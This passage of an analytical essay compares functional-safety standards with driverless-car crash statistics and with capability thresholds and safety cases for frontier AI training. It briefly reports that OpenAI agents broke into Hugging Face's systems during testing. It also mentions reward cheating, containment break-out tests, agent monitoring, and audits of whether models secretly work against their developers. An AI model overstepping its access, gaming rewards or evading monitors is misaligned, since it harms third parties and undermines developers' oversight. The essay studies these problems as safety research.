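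A low average crash rate could not have protected Cruise from suspension. Regulators get much of their evidence about driverless cars from the companies that run them, so an average based on crash reports is much weaker evidence if the company may leave out the worst part of a crash. The suspension followed from the trust definition, since regulators no longer had good grounds to rely on what Cruise told them.

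It is unclear whether the car was dependable under the failure definition. Few pedestrians end up underneath a driverless car after another vehicle has hit them, so this failure might have been rare enough to accept, unlike the one in Tempe. California had not said how many such injuries it would accept, and a single event isn't enough to establish how often they would have happened.

### Waymo's crash rates

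Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a much longer record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
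| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the human figures were exact. They aren't, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

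Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies behind these comparisons, and peer-reviewed journals published them. One of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with an injury, compared with 169 for human drivers, and they now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures include every crash regardless of fault, so in some of these another driver will have hit the Waymo car from behind.

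### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo derives the human rates from police records and traffic counts, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison depends heavily on which city's benchmark is used. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco one. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the one for Phoenix.

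Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32%. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which may understate its advantage there. The benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the difference, and neither of these choices has nearly that large an effect.

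The results don't extend to other conditions. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo adds that its cities get little snow, and that the comparison leaves out freeways and can't adjust for the time of day. The miles also come from many versions of the software. More than a third of the miles date from 2026, and Waymo acknowledges that splitting the total by version would leave too few per version for firm statistics.

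The greatest difficulty for a regulator who wants cars to match a "careful and competent" driver is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but no one knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims in that study than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. The second comparison removes the effect of old cars, but it still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

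Researchers can avoid the problem of mileage by comparing the mix of crashes. If Waymo has cut intersection crashes more than other kinds, they should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes this comparison using crash reports from every company that files them, and its results agree with Waymo's about intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

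Outsiders can download Waymo's data and repeat its calculations, but they still depend on crash reports that Waymo writes itself. Waymo has to file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which can investigate inconsistencies.

### Failures without a crash

Crash rates leave out failures that happen to hurt nobody. Drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Austin's school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke that rule. In one, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles by updating their software.

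On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, and its recall filing reported no collisions. The NTSB is investigating separately, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

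This is a rare case in which somebody can write down what the car should do. The rule "Stop while the red lights are flashing" can be written without defining a person, so each violation was plainly a failure. But nobody has published how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly, so the 25 recorded violations don't give a failure rate. Each violation could have killed a child, yet none of them falls under any of the four rows of the table.

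The learned software may not be to blame for all of them. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that there were no children. As in Tempe, a human meant as a safeguard contributed to the failure.

The same summary describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Human drivers make mistakes more or less separately, but one gap in a fleet's software can stop dozens of cars at once, and an average per mile doesn't reflect that difference.

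NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to The Verge Today (2026), Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and the child reported minor injuries.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports them together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three or four deaths over the same distance. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required to show that automated cars kill no more often than human drivers, but that figure applies only if none of the cars was in a fatal crash. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, it would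 reach that distance in the spring of 2027.

Even a record with no deaths would support only a modest claim. Waymo would need to drive about 5.5 billion miles without a death to show that deaths had fallen by 95%, as serious injuries apparently have, which would take more than 25 years at that pace. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for driving on city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

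Waymo also can't yet show that it meets the EU's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. At an average of 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths in that time, Waymo could claim only that its rate is below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is nearly three times the EU's limit.

Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles driven by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal mistakes that human drivers make, but they don't cover new kinds that only software would make, such as driving off with somebody under the car.

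### A verdict needs a limit

If the limit is the average human driver, as it is under positive risk balance, Waymo's cars have been dependable on injuries by a wide margin, but there is too little evidence to judge them on deaths. Nobody has the data to compare Waymo with a careful and competent driver. If the limit is traffic law, which allows no violations, the cars have failed to meet it around school buses. Regulators haven't said how many violations they would tolerate, if any.

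Before each software release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough by checking the new version against acceptance criteria in its safety case. It says its published crash data aren't meant to settle that question. Waymo may therefore have set limits in advance, but its safety data page doesn't give them, so an outsider can't tell whether 183 injury crashes were more or fewer than it had been prepared to accept.

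## Do the definition and the standards reach general-purpose models?

Waymo's cars, the factory truck and ACAS Xu each have a job chosen before development began, but a general-purpose model does not. Its developer trains one large network on text, and often images, and customers then use it to draft contracts, answer medical questions or write software. Whether it has failed and what harm it can do both depend on what a particular customer wanted from it.

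### A robot that takes requests

Suppose the factory buys a wheeled robot with an arm. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text, turns the workers' spoken requests into commands such as "go to shelf 4", "grip" and "release". The company that trained the model did not have factories in mind.

The first step of a functional safety process, setting the scope, still works. Engineers can write down which hall the robot moves in, who works there and how much the arm can lift. The process fails at the next step, hazard analysis. With the truck, engineers started from one function, moving pallets, and asked how it could hurt somebody. But the robot's function is whatever the next worker asks for. Suppose a worker asks it to hold down a switch while he clears a jam in a metal press. The switch signals that the press's guard is closed, so the press can now start with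 his hands inside. The robot interpreted the request correctly and carried it out, but in doing so it disabled another machine's safety function.

The engineers could try to list the possible requests. With 300 objects, 20 actions and 50 places, there are 300,000 requests and 90 billion sequences of two. Most of the requests are harmless or absurd, but the danger in the others often comes from something that isn't in the request, such as what the switch is for.

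The later steps depend on the list of hazards. The engineers based the truck's SIL on an estimate that somebody would need it to stop once every two years. Nobody can make that estimate for the switch. The demand rate may be zero until one worker discovers the trick and shows the others, and then it may be ten times a day. Without a demand rate, the engineers can't calculate a permitted failure probability, so they have no SIL to design for.

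General models have no defined operating conditions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that they have so many applications that evaluating their safety is intractable. She also warns against borrowing methods from hardware. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers make a table of a machine's parts, the ways each can fail and what would follow. This works for the motor in the robot's gripper because its maker knows how often it sticks. The model would get a single row, "gives a wrong command", with no failure rate and nearly every accident in the factory as a possible effect.

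Khlaaf recommends methods that start from the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, and proposes giving every AI system an operational design domain like a driverless car's. For the robot, that means losing most of the generality the factory paid for. Engineers could put a short hand-written program between the model and the motors that accepts 12 kinds of part and 6 delivery points, limits speed and force, and blocks everything else. An engineer can then examine each of the 72 possible deliveries, assuming the model might trigger it at the worst possible moment. The switch is no longer a problem, because the program blocks "hold". Nobody has to show that the model is reliable.

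### Dependable for what?

The 2004 definition of dependability is easier to apply to the robot than the standards are. The factory's engineers didn't train the model, but they decided what the robot is for, so the robot has failed if it brings the wrong part. The model by itself delivers no particular service, so we can't say whether it is dependable until somebody decides what it will be used for.

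Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular design under requirements for that type of aircraft and never approve a generic vehicle.

Suppliers sell general-purpose software, such as operating systems, for use in safety systems. IEC 61508 allows for this through a safety manual, in which the supplier describes the element and justifies its claims about it. IEC's 2025 draft has a mandatory annex on what the manual should contain. A model's supplier could write one too, but would have little to put in it. It could report test scores but couldn't promise that the model will never mistake a safety switch for a handle, whereas an operating system's supplier can promise that one program won't write into another's memory.

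### Khlaaf's complaint about the word "safety"

AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment, which is making a system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineering also covers the harm a system can cause by meeting its requirements. The robot at the switch, for example, did what the worker wanted. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate alignment with safety can avoid asking whom their system might harm when it works as intended.

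Khlaaf argues that good intentions do not remove the need for a risk assessment, because a well-meant specification can still lead to harm that nobody explored. She is surely right about this robot, although a developer might answer that a properly aligned one would have refused because human values include protecting the worker's hands. To refuse, the robot would have needed information about what the switch did, and someone would have had to consider that a person might ask it to hold one down.

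In 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, extended the argument to who sets the limits on risk. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, the same figure that HSE later used for the public. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no comparable deliberation has taken place for AI, and that companies have instead set their own limits, which they justify by citing an arms race with China and speculative catastrophes.

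They accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", and one of their main examples is how the companies use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's framework referred to basing a robustness target on a safety case. That reverses the usual order, in which the target comes from a risk analysis and the safety case has to show that the system meets it.

The claim that limits are missing is better supported than the claim that they are being relaxed. Khlaaf and Myers West take most of their examples from the military, such as the Israeli army's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. If that evidence is right, an army is using software that an ordinary assessment might reject, which is different from an authority relaxing a numerical limit. Their account of the older industries is also generous. They say that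 American limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but a committee filled in ISO 26262's table of grades, and the EU lets makers of driverless cars define their own acceptance criteria, subject to approval.

### What defenders of capability thresholds can reply

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies with such thresholds as protocols for keeping risk at an acceptable level. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and has counted twelve of them.

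One defence is that the harms in question have no accident record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if, among other things, it could lead to severe harm that nobody could cause with the tools of about 2021. Engineers can't estimate the rate of something that has never happened, but they can test whether a model is able to do it. IEC 61508 likewise doesn't try to quantify the systematic failures of hand-written software. Unlike the framework, though, it begins with a tolerable risk.

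A later incident has also weakened part of the criticism, Khlaaf and Myers West's objection in April 2025 to the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it was a failure in the 2004 sense, and alignment work that would have prevented it counts as fault prevention. The incident doesn't justify the thresholds themselves, and the agents were working in a particular test environment with particular network connections, the kind of context Khlaaf wants developers to analyse.

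Some safety engineers are trying to adapt their methods to these models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate on safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". They come from the University of York, where AMLAS was written, and they keep the traditional definition of a safety case. In 2025, Habli and others had proposed a general scheme, the BIG Argument. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that the BIG Argument tries to make such arguments easier to verify, but object that it sets no concrete limits and lets "AI advisors" decide what is acceptable.

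### A capability threshold beside a SIL target

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each area it tracks, High and Critical. Here is the Critical one for cybersecurity beside the truck's SIL 3:

| | SIL 3 for stopping the truck | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | How often the safety function fails when somebody needs it | What the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
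| Harm in view | The death of one worker | Death or grave injury of thousands, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Who sets it | The factory, from a tolerable risk that a regulator or committee may have chosen | OpenAI, whose internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how harm could arise |
| Who judges the result | An independent department or organisation | The same group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees |
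| What follows on the wrong side | The truck needs a better detector or some other protection | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards for that level |

A model that crosses a capability threshold has become more hazardous, whatever its protection. The threshold is therefore closer to the first half of an ASIL assessment, in which engineers grade the hazard, than to a SIL target, which a truck misses if it has too little protection. The counterpart of a SIL would be a limit on how often the safeguards may fail, but the framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

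A numerical limit is at least conceivable. Suppose that society tolerated one disaster in 10,000 years from a company's models, that 100 people a year made a serious attempt to misuse them for one, and that an attempt which got past the safeguards had a 1% chance of succeeding:

attempts per year × chance that the safeguards fail × chance of success = tolerable disasters per year

100 × *p* × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, so *p* = 10⁻⁴

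The safeguards could fail on one attempt in 10,000, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. All three inputs are invented, and better ones would be hard to get. The failures would also differ from the truck's, because workers don't look for postures that the detector misses, but somebody who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards will use it again and may publish it. The chance of failure could then rise overnight from one in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

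None of this helps the factory with its robot, because an injury such as a crushed hand would fall far below the level of harm these thresholds cover. OpenAI says it also works on harms below its definition of severe.

### When a model came near the line

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The framework prescribed a halt until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter standards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some Astra training met the new standards, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It applied its strictest security requirements to any work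 that involved Astra.

The threshold evidently had an expensive effect. But OpenAI, the company that had to stop, also wrote the conditions for starting again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Limits change in ordinary engineering too. The air traffic control project's permitted outage grew a hundredfold, but that change was made in a contract with a customer.

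In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities. OpenAI's leaders later proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they say society should decide how far. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values. Perplexity is also less directly tied to harm than the cybersecurity threshold, because it doesn't describe a dangerous act.

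OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Khlaaf warned in 2023 against confusing such management standards with assessments of a particular system's risks.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

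The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the technical advice. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, any one of them could veto the run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

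Training may be the best place to start, because a training run happens on known computers for a known purpose, which gives it something like an operational design domain. People can write down and test a requirement like "no traffic leaves this cluster", but not "the model is aligned". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This resembles the program that restricts the factory robot, since the safety argument depends mainly on the barrier and less on the model behind it.

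The company also monitors what its agents do. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical boundaries, the responsible teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Whether a total of one hour is fast enough depends on how quickly an agent can do serious damage, so a safety case would have to state that time and justify it.

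Under IEC 61508, the assessor at SIL 4 should be a separate organisation, so the final judgement would not rest with the company's own managers. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

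Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, which matters because employees often know which parts of an argument are weak. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

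### When a model writes the code

A language model can affect the truck without running on it if programmers use the model to write or check the truck's software. The standards then treat the model as a tool. A model that writes code belongs with compilers, and one that reviews code belongs with testing tools.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is set to be more explicit about "off-line support tools", which developers use before the software goes into operation. IEC's 2025 draft has a mandatory annex that covers planning how to use and qualify a tool, classifying it in the context of its use, and the documentation its users need. Context makes a large difference for a language model, because a mistake in a suggested variable name is only a nuisance, but a model that writes the module that stores people's positions needs at least as much justification as a compiler if nobody reads the code.

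That justification would be hard to produce. A developer can qualify a compiler with a large set of test programs because the programming language has a written definition, so each test has a right answer. English has no such definition. A model might turn the sentence "The list keeps every object it receives" into an unlimited list today and a list with room for sixteen objects tomorrow, and the supplier might replace the model next month.

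The practical alternative is to trust the output only as far as engineers have checked it. They can read generated code, trace each line to a requirement and test it. In TR 5469's terms, the model is at usage level B1, where there is no recognised route for a class III technology. But code that engineers have fully verified could reasonably be placed in class I.

Checking takes time, and time is what the programmers hoped to save, so they may ask a second model to do it. Suppose the first model puts a dangerous fault into one module in 100 and the second overlooks one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one module in 1,000 keeps its fault. If half of the first model's faults come from a misunderstanding that the second shares, the second overlooks all of those and a tenth of the rest:

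0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055

That is about one module in 180. Two models trained on much of the same public code may well share mistakes, as the 27 student programs did. Using one model to write both the code and its tests is riskier still, because if it writes code for at most sixteen objects in the aisle, its tests probably won't include a seventeenth.

Researchers can score generated code against a standard's coding rules and technique tables, which would help a company preparing for an assessment. The score would measure conformity, but the evidence that conformity lowers failure rates was already weak for code written by people, so a high score would not establish how often the generated code fails. To measure that, researchers would have to count the dangerous faults found after release, as McDermid proposed for software at different SILs, and record which modules a model had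 written.
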